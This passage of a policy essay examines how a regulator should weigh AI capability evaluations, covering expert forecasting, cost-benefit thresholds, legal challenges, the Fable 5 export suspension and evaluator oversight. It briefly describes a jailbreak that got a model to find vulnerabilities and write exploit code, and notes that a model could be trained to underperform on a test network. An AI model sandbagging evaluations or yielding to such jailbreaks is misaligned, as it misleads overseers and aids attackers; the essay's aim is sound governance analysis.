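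For numbers that no experiment can supply soon enough, the agency can use *structured expert judgement*, a family of procedures for collecting estimates from several specialists without letting the loudest one decide. A workable version would go like this:

1. An official writes a question that later events could settle, such as whether any team will get this model to complete Zero Energy within six months.
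2. Each of perhaps six specialists reads the same file alone and writes down a low, a best and a high estimate, with reasons.
3. A coordinator circulates the estimates without names, and the specialists discuss why they differ.
4. Each revises the estimates privately.
5. The agency combines the final estimates, usually by taking the median, and keeps the originals.

The specialists read the evidence separately before they meet so that they don't sway each other's first estimates. If a respected specialist opens the meeting by saying that the model is harmless, the other five may simply agree, and the agency will think it has six opinions when it has one. Ye cites research in which people who overlook how much their sources have in common can give the first report too much influence. The agency should pass the spread of original estimates on to whoever makes the decision, because it shows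 how much the specialists disagreed. If five specialists say 0.1 and the sixth says 0.7, the agency should first find out what the sixth has noticed.

Specialists in AI evaluation are also a small group, and many of them have worked together, so six of them may overlook the same things. Inviting one or two professional penetration testers, or people who have taught beginners in a laboratory, might add more than inviting another evaluator.

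Finally, the agency should score its forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break Zero Energy. If one did, a forecaster who had given that a 10% chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it a 40% chance would score 0.36. One forecast proves little, because unlikely things happen, but after thirty or forty the agency will know which advisers' forecasts deserve more weight.

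The forecasts available so far suggest that an agency should score forecasters' accuracy separately for each field. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Hong and colleagues found about 7% and 5%, so the forecasters had greatly overestimated the AI. AISI made the opposite error in its forecasts about hacking. An agency that responded to the trial by discounting every alarming prediction would have been badly unprepared for Zero Energy. The agency should also expect its scores to become less reliable over time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow. This is also a forecast, and someone should record and score it.

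### Fixed rules or judgement

An agency could avoid many of these arguments by scoring the evidence with a fixed rule. For example, it might count a model as able to attack a corporate network if the model completes The Last Ones in at least three of ten runs with a budget of 100 million tokens.

There is a good case for such rules. A developer can work out beforehand how the agency will classify its model, and rival companies get the same treatment. An official can't quietly shade an estimate because a minister wants the model on sale, since anyone who wants a different answer has to change the rule in public. Judgement is easier to influence, because an official can lower a prior from 0.30 to 0.15 and justify it with one plausible sentence. A rule is also much easier to defend to a developer's lawyers than the median of six opinions.

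Under a rule with a fixed threshold, a small chance difference in test results can change the outcome. A model whose true success rate is 30% will get at least three successes in ten attempts only about 62% of the time. If its developer may ask for one retest and submit the lower score, the chance of staying below that threshold rises from 38% to 62%, with no change in the model. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the one network used in the test, or submit an early checkpoint and release a later one. The agency can forbid each of these tricks once it has thought of it.

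Rules in this field also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones. By May, GPT-5.5 had done it in 3 of 10 attempts. A rule based only on that network would presumably put GPT-5.5 in the same class as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke a far better defended one in every run. AISI had already said in April that test networks without defences would no longer be hard enough to tell the best models apart. AISI also keeps its token limit on shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million so that results stay comparable over time, but says this now understates what the latest models can do.

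AISI uses the limit for its trend and a much larger budget for its simulated networks, and an agency could divide its own work similarly. Rules suit the parts where consistency matters most, including how many runs to require, how to score cheating, when to write down the prior and what counts as a verified success. Officials have to use judgement for the rest, such as deciding whether a new kind of attack makes the old proxy irrelevant. The agency could also adopt a default formula for combining reports and let officials depart from it if they record the reason and both numbers at the time. After about twenty departures, the agency could compare the officials' scores with the formula's, and it should give officials less freedom to overrule the formula if the formula had done better. Each rule should also expire in less than a year, because hacking ability has recently been doubling in less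 than five months.

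## How an agency acts on uncertain evidence and answers for it

An official who thinks there is a 15% chance that a model can take over a hospital's network still has to decide whether people may use the model. That decision depends both on the probability, which depends on evidence about the model, and on how bad it would be to wrongly allow or wrongly block it. Officials who judge these separately can tell whether they disagree about the probability or about the consequences, and more testing will help only if they disagree about the probability.

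### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose that restricting a model costs society an amount *C*, mostly in lost uses, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the model has the capability, the restriction averts an expected harm *L*. If the probability of the capability is *p*, the restriction is worth its cost when *p·L > C*, or:

*p > C / L*

If *L* is ten times *C*, the agency should restrict the model whenever the probability is above 0.10. In the earlier illustration, the probability was about 0.15 after one clean report and about 0.07 after two independent ones, so the agency should restrict the model after one clean report and release it after two. One clean report isn't enough because the agency started at a probability of 0.30 and the evaluator misses four capabilities in ten.

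The agency can use the same figures to calculate what the second evaluation is worth. Of 1,000 such models, 806 got a clean first report, and 120 of those have the capability. Restricting all 806 would cost 806*C*. If a second evaluator tests them first, it finds the capability in 72 of the 120 and wrongly reports it in about 14 of the 686 without it. The agency restricts those 86 and releases the other 720, of which 48 have the capability and cause harm of 10*C* each. The total cost is 86*C* + 480*C* = 566*C*. This saves 240*C*, or about 0.30*C* for each model tested, so the agency should pay at most that much per model for the second evaluation. If a restriction costs $100 million, it could spend up to about $30 million per model.

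A test has this kind of value only if its result could change the decision. If there is an even chance that the second evaluator repeats the first one's errors, two clean reports leave the probability at about 0.11. The agency would restrict the model whatever the second report said, so it should pay nothing for that report. A clean second report wouldn't change the decision about a model that the first evaluator had flagged, either. The probability would fall only from 0.93 to 0.84, so the agency would do better to spend the money checking whether the first result was genuine.

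### Where the rule needs care

Nobody knows *L* precisely, so officials should average the harms they think possible. If they think *L* is equally likely to be 4*C* or 20*C*, the average is 12*C* and the threshold is about 0.08. Averaging the thresholds for the two cases, 0.25 and 0.05, would give 0.15, which makes the agency too lenient because it gives too little weight to the larger harm.

For some dangers, even a range of probabilities may be guesswork. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that AI may cause harms to which nobody can assign a probability, or that nobody has imagined. It also warns against imposing the harshest restriction just because someone can describe a terrible outcome. The rule still helps somewhat, because an official who wants to restrict a model at a probability of 0.01 has to argue that the harm is at least a hundred times the cost.

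*L* also includes only the harm that the restriction prevents. If criminals can do the same thing with another company's model, restricting this one prevents very little harm, however dangerous the model is.

The rule treats the decision as final, but an agency can sometimes reverse it. Suppose the developer hosts the model, and the agency could notice misuse and withdraw the model in time to avert half the harm. Restricting the model beforehand would avert only an additional 5*C* of harm. The threshold therefore rises to 0.20 (ignoring the cost of the withdrawal), so the agency should release a model at 0.15. For an open-weight model, the threshold stays at 0.10 because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

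Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback, though it may be smaller than officials expect. If *C* and *L* build up evenly over a year and the second evaluation takes a month, the value of the evaluation falls from 0.30*C* to 0.27*C* when the agency restricts the model during that month, and to 0.23*C* when it leaves the model on sale.

The agency can often choose something between release and a ban, such as letting only approved organisations use the model. Suppose this partial restriction costs a fifth as much as a ban and averts 70% of the harm. The table shows the expected cost of each choice when *L* is ten times *C*.

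| Evidence | Probability | Release | Partial restriction | Full restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean reports | 0.07 | 0.70*C* | 0.41*C* | *C* |
| One clean report | 0.15 | 1.50*C* | 0.65*C* | *C* |
| One positive report | 0.93 | 9.30*C* | 2.99*C* | *C* |

The partial restriction is now the best option after either one or two clean reports, so officials who disagree about the second evaluator can still agree on what to do.

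### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, an evaluator's report might leave a 15% probability that a model has a dangerous capability. The developer could release the model under a law that lets an agency block it only by showing that the capability is more likely than not. It could not release the model under a law that first requires the developer to show that the probability is below 5%.

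Neither law matches the threshold of 0.10, so both lead to mistakes. Under the first, an agency would allow the release of a model at 0.49, and society would lose nearly 4*C* more than if the agency had restricted it. Under the second, the agency would refuse a model at 0.06, and society would lose 0.4*C* more than if the agency had allowed its release. Mistakes under the second law are smaller, but there could be far more of them if most new models are harmless and their developers can't prove it.

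Drug companies work under a law of the second kind. Carpenter and Ezell describe drug approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise collect, so the company runs more trials. Companies also make most of their money from their newest drugs, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one.

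The burden of proof affects how much evidence there is. A developer that can release its model when the evidence is unclear has little reason to pay for a test that might clarify it. If unclear evidence kept the model off the market, the developer would pay for more tests, but it would also have a stronger motive to find a lenient evaluator.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on measurement. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the harm, and they have decades of data on problems such as liver damage. A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, whereas retraining a model or giving it a better harness may change its risks. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other rules could narrow these differences. They also report that companies often don't keep the promises they make at approval. Five years after the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA)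 approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. An agency that permits a model's release on condition of later tests should therefore give the permission an expiry date.

### Contesting a decision in Europe

The European Commission can stop a model quickly on fairly thin evidence, but it must give the developer a proper hearing before imposing a fine. Under Article 5 of its regulation on evaluations, it may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that, at first sight, the evidence points to a breach.

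That last condition could be hard to meet, because having a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. If an evaluator reports that a model can attack hospitals, officials still need some evidence that the developer neglected a duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce that risk. Article 5 sets no limit on how long an interim order may last, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days. Article 5 also doesn't mention a right to reply before an order takes effect, though the general right to a hearing in EU law may fill that gap.

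If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Twenty-one days is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 or more that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that wanted to repeat the evaluator's tests would probably have to ask for an extension.

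The developer also cannot see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive. If the case relies on the evaluator's report, the developer should then receive a redacted copy. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see almost the whole file unredacted, but they are not allowed to tell their client what they have read. This is awkward in a dispute about capabilities, because the developer's own engineers are the most likely to spot a mistake in a test harness. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version of a document that the developer may see, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases.

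The Commission can reopen a case it has dropped if the information turns out to have been wrong or the model's systemic risks change significantly. This rule is sensible because the evidence goes out of date within months.

### Contesting a decision in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, American courts can usually set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary. The judges would ask whether the agency had considered the important evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision, but they wouldn't test the model again. An agency that had written down its prior, its reasons for trusting the evaluator and its estimates of *C* and *L* would be well prepared for such a review.

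Export controls, which the government used to restrict an AI model in 2026, are much harder to challenge. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that Congress had barred judicial review of the export rules in dispute. In March 2025, a government notice declared all federal efforts to control the movement of technology across the border a "foreign affairs function" under the APA, a category that the Act partly exempts. The lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected courts to make the final decision on whether that category applies. Donohue (2026) finds in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts have been narrowing the foreign affairs exception. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security,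 and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming that a developer would win.

A developer could also argue that the restriction violates its freedom of speech. American courts are very suspicious of *prior restraint*, or stopping speech before it happens. To stop a newspaper from publishing secrets, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. An evaluator's estimate of 15% would fall far short of that standard.

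Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that a licensing system for AI models would face an easier test. They regard a model's weights as instructions to a machine and so probably not protected speech, though the algorithms used in training and the text that people produce with a model probably are. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either software or AI output. If a court did treat a model as speech, Mark and Scher say, a licensing system would need four safeguards:

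- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

They add that a system that regulates what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses, might not need these safeguards. Courts are more lenient towards such rules and have upheld several restrictions on software because of what the software could do.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with the drug model, where the company must prove its case. If the safeguard applied, an ambiguous report would normally lead to release. Congress could still require developers to test their models and hand over the results, but the agency would have to use those results to justify a refusal.

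### Whether secret tests can support a public decision

A developer can't respond to a capability test it knows nothing about, and the public can't judge it, however good the agency's reasons for keeping it secret. Secrecy can also cause problems for the government in court. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid prosecuting people who leak secrets because a trial might reveal more of them. An agency whose whole case is classified might likewise prefer to drop a restriction rather than defend it.

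An agency can safely publish most of what people need to judge its decision. It can keep the tasks secret and still release the question it asked, the threshold, the model version, the budget, the number of attempts and the number of successes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the Commerce Department could explain what threat it is addressing, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same problem. Officials can disclose all of this without describing an attack.

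The agency could let experts chosen by the developer, with security clearance where necessary, examine the test's tasks and rerun them on the same copy of the model. The experts could then tell a judge in private what they thought was wrong with the test. The public would still have to trust other people's judgement, but some of those people would have a strong motive to find mistakes. A test that only the agency and its own evaluator have seen seems too weak to support anything longer than a brief emergency order.

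### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

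The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials supplied evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

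Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous, or that the Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Under the rule, *p* was close to 1, and the argument was about *L*. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who used this jailbreak gained almost nothing, so blocking it averted almost no harm. The burden on the company was heavy, because it had to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

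*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the order. If officials thought that foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This argument is reasonable for the first day or two, when the jailbreak might have been a sign of a wider weakness. But the controls lasted 18 days, even though Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models produced the same results, and officials could have checked this very quickly.

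The government has published little to justify the order, so almost everything the public knows about the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. flyingpenguin's blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* reports that the security specialist Katie Moussouris, apparently the only independent expert to have read the Amazon report, called the order misguided. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the federal testing centre. He added that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and that the law did not require one.

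The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It is also doubtful whether a company exports its model when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer, since the user never sees the weights or the code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised this objection.

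On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to suspend the model.

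*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Under the June executive order, participation in government testing was to be voluntary. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

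### Whether to require vetting at all

In *Check Before Launch*, published by the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) concludes that Congress should make vetting compulsory. He argues that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a developer can leave a voluntary process at any time. The Fable order came from officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, and he thinks decisions made this way will look political even when they aren't.

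Sexton wants an independent evaluation before every frontier release and continued evaluations afterwards. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Officials would consult the intelligence agencies and explain these decisions as openly as they could. CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the work, though he says CAISI would need at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. He also points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

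These criteria describe a good process, but not what a model would have to do to fail. Anthropic's more specific proposal for grading jailbreaks would score each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Fable jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first measure. An agency shouldn't let developers write its rules, but criteria like these, published beforehand, would have directed officials to the right question in June.

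The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that vetting models is a mistake. It says that whoever has the power to approve models can use it to punish companies the government dislikes, and that the temptation is greater with a product people use to express opinions. It also expects companies to gain influence over the officials who vet them, and considers a process like the FDA's too heavy for such a fast-moving technology. Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years to reach a decision, and that giving release decisions to the executive branch would invite interference from the White House.

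The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Cato Institute thinks the informal system is in some ways worse than an FDA for AI, because a formal process would at least provide published reasons and a chance to appeal. Cato wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks. The Fable case supports both sides on this point, since most of what went wrong came from officials acting without a published standard or a duty to explain themselves. The case is much weaker evidence about whether a vetting system with clear rules would work.

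People still disagree about whether a developer should need permission before releasing a model. The case for requiring it is strongest for powerful models whose weights anyone will be able to download, because the agency can stop them only before release. If a model stays on the developer's computers, the agency could instead require testing and have the power to suspend the model for a few weeks, provided it publishes its reasons and the developer can quickly challenge the suspension in court. This would probably prevent much of the same harm without delaying every harmless release.

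## What the agency must be able to do itself

An agency that suspends a model may have to explain to a judge why it believed the evaluator's report, and it can't do this if nobody on its staff understands the test. Outsiders can do most of the testing, but the agency needs enough skill to ask for the right test and recognise a bad one. It also has to make the final decision itself.

### Dividing the work

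| Task | Can outsiders do it? | What can go wrong if they do it all |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | They can advise | The evaluator tests what it already knows how to test |
| Choosing the evaluator | No | A lenient evaluator gets the job |
| Running the tests | Mostly | The agency's own skill fades |
| Repeating part of the work | Partly | Officials never learn what a careful test involves |
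| Judging the reports | They can advise | Evaluators end up marking one another's work |
| Deciding | No | A private body chooses how much risk the public bears |

The agency must write the question itself, because the wording can determine the answer. The answer to "Can this model take over a hospital's network?" may change once the question specifies a one-week limit, a $10,000 budget and a stolen password to start from. An evaluator left to choose will naturally prefer the version that suits its existing tools. The agency must also make the final decision, because that decision depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be, and skill at hacking doesn't qualify anyone to settle that for the public.

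An agency that contracts out all its testing gradually loses the ability to judge it. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $500,000 and a careless one $300,000, and both produce a long report that finds no dangerous capability. Officials who can't tell which evaluation was careful will tend to buy the cheaper one. The careful evaluator must then cut corners or lose the contract, and after a few rounds the agency may have only careless evaluators to choose from. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's account of used cars whose buyers can't spot the bad ones.

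Officials' knowledge also goes out of date. An official who last ran a hacking test when 10 million tokens was a generous budget might see nothing wrong with a report on a test that stopped there. And the officials best able to spot the problem are likely to leave for jobs where they can still run tests.

An agency need not have a huge staff to keep this skill. If it commissions 20 evaluations a year and each takes three people two months, repeating a fifth of the work would take two people full time. Perhaps a dozen more could write the questions, read the reports and build one new test a year. That is far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues suggest for public bodies that do the most sensitive testing themselves. The agency's staff would still need computing power, secure rooms and access to the models.

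### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

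The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who needed full details of the change did not get them.

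The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Certification assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of employees in this role reported feeling undue pressure.

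The FAA had no rule requiring it to reconsider the delegation when the design changed, and it had too few informed staff to notice that it should. Congress later barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react.

The comparison with AI is closest when an agency relies on a developer's own tests. An outside evaluator has a weaker conflict of interest than a Boeing employee did. But AI models change during development more easily than aircraft do, and a developer may sincerely describe a large change as a small one. An agency's decision to delegate should therefore expire whenever the model, its tools or the developer's account of them changes materially. The FAA also had decades of engineering experience to fall back on, which no AI agency has.

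### The implants nobody tested

In the European Union, manufacturers of many medical devices choose and pay a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check that products meet the law. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, checked the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received them. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants.

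According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices, but had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

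A surprise check of the product was missing. European rules now require unannounced audits, with tests of samples, at least once every five years.

An AI agency could make the same mistake if it only checked whether a developer followed its own safety plan, which is all that the Illinois audits require. Flawless records don't prove that the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested. To check, the agency could record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with that of the weights in use, or open an ordinary customer account and rerun a few tests without warning. The comparison with PIP ends there, because no single test can establish that a model lacks a capability, whereas a laboratory can establish that an implant contains the wrong silicone. PIP also deliberately deceived its inspectors, while an AI developer might mislead an agency without knowing it.

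### Three agencies in 2026

The American, British and European bodies that test models each have a different weakness. The American centre, CAISSI, is the weakest overall. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Sexton puts the figure at $15 million, but either budget is small. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

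CAISI also hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

| Body | Resources | What it can do itself | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year; no permanent director | Tests models, but has stopped publishing its reports | None; developers volunteer |
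| UK AISI | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Designs and runs some of the hardest hacking tests, with some outside help | None; developers volunteer |
| EU AI Office | A planned staff of about 140 when it opened in 2024, including lawyers and economists | Can evaluate models with its own staff, but has little public record of doing so | Can order access; the Commission can fine |

AISI seems best qualified to judge other people's tests, because it builds its own and publishes enough detail for outsiders to find the flaws. But a developer can refuse it access. The AI Office can compel access but has shown much less of what it could do with it. In June it was still collecting advice on how qualified and independent the evaluators that developers hire should be. It planned an online workshop on the question, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and it chose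 participants partly for their experience of testing models. This is a sensible way to learn, although many of the people with that experience will have to follow the rules they recommend.

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, quoted by the Associated Press, asks what role government testers have when companies are also being encouraged to hire outside evaluators. Somebody has to know when those evaluators are wrong, and a government team can fill that role even if it tests only a few models a year.

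### Influence and independence

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable suspension lends some support to their argument, because if the centre's testers had been involved, they might have pointed out on the first day that weaker models could produce the same exploit.

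Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, or that politics will decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. The public most needs to see findings that contradict the president's policy, but an acting director who reports informally to the president's staff is poorly placed to publish them.

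The centre can have some influence and still keep some independence. Its director could brief the White House as often as anyone liked, provided that the law gave the director a fixed term and required the centre to publish each finding by a set date, with any secrets removed. The president's officials could then reject the advice but not rewrite it. The centre now has an informal line to the White House without the safeguards of a permanent director and regular publication.

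### California's registry and its credential

California has gone further than other American states in regulating AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling a "covered" audit in the state. They must stay independent of the companies they audit, anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, auditors must also keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work.

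The legislature weakened the bill's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also defines a covered audit as a check of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so someone who only tests what a model can do apparently would not need to register.

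The second law creates a voluntary credential, the *independent verification organization*. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria on technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. Applicants must list the benchmarks they propose to use. The agency can suspend an organisation for misrepresentation, poor records, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

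But no company has to hire one of these organisations, and a company that does may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation reports to the state once a year on its methods, funding and governance, but the report doesn't have to include findings about any model. The law also doesn't require the state to repeat any of the organisation's tests, so officials could supervise an organisation for years without learning whether its conclusions were right.

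CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original bill would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers. In a lawsuit, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a case. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a developer could have bought legal protection from a certifier of its choice.

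A later version would have set up a state commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Amendments in August removed the commission. The software industry group BSA welcomed the change but still called a state framework for verifiers premature. BSA has a point that standards written too early can lock in poor methods, but the commission was the body that would have needed to learn which methods were poor.

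### What the governor's experts want

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027. In the order, he also asked a group of experts whether frontier developers should have to keep a verification organisation on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

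Newsom published the group's recommendations on 18 November. The group's members were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown.

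CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also recommend that the state license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and that they ask California to consider having officials assign evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. Assignment would relieve that pressure more than licensing could, but it would work well only if the officials could tell which evaluator was good at which job.

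Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing project. Evaluators would benefit from computing that doesn't come from a developer. But while audits remain voluntary, the surcharge could lead companies to order fewer of them to save money. Charging developers according to their size would avoid this.

All of this needs new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, he does not mention who should assign evaluators.

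*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's general approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Ziosi et al. say the state will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators. So far, California has done more to credential potential verifiers than to build a team that could check them.

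### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would fill this gap with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish bad work, and a federal agency approves its standards. The AI version would also write standards subject to government approval, and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope it could move as fast as the private sector, which ordinary agencies seldom do.

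The accounting board's inspectors review the working papers of selected audits and look for what the auditor missed, so they have to be competent auditors themselves. An AI board would need competent testers for the same reason. If it only collected auditors' declarations of independence, it would repeat the mistake made with PIP.

Accreditation should also be specific to a field. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers and specialist endorsements, and a good hacking team may know nothing about biological viruses. Accreditation should not require years of experience, because that would favour the few organisations that developers have already given access. A Broadband Breakfast profile, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), notes that Bogen's think tank has warned of capture and "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established firms from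 competition. Applicants could instead take a practical exam on models with deliberately hidden abilities. A new team that found eight out of ten hidden abilities would get a licence ahead of a famous one that found four. Since methods age quickly, every licence holder should retake the exam each year.

### Research centres on the government's side

The Federation of American Scientists proposes relying on the Defense Department's existing federally funded research centres. Their contracts restrict outside work, so developers don't fund them. The proposal names the university laboratories, the Institute for Defense Analyses and a security centre run by MITRE.

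The Federation compares its plan with the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an assessor examines the service and government officials decide whether to authorise it. That division of work is right, and the centres could start work sooner than a new board could.

Adding the centres as assessors would take time, so they would have to work alongside the agencies to finish within the 30 days that the June executive order allows. Their strengths are in defence and cybersecurity, so the government would still have to look elsewhere for people who have taught beginners to grow viruses. The officials who receive the centres' reports would still need to understand them, or they would depend on a contractor as the FAA depended on Boeing.

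### Too few evaluators

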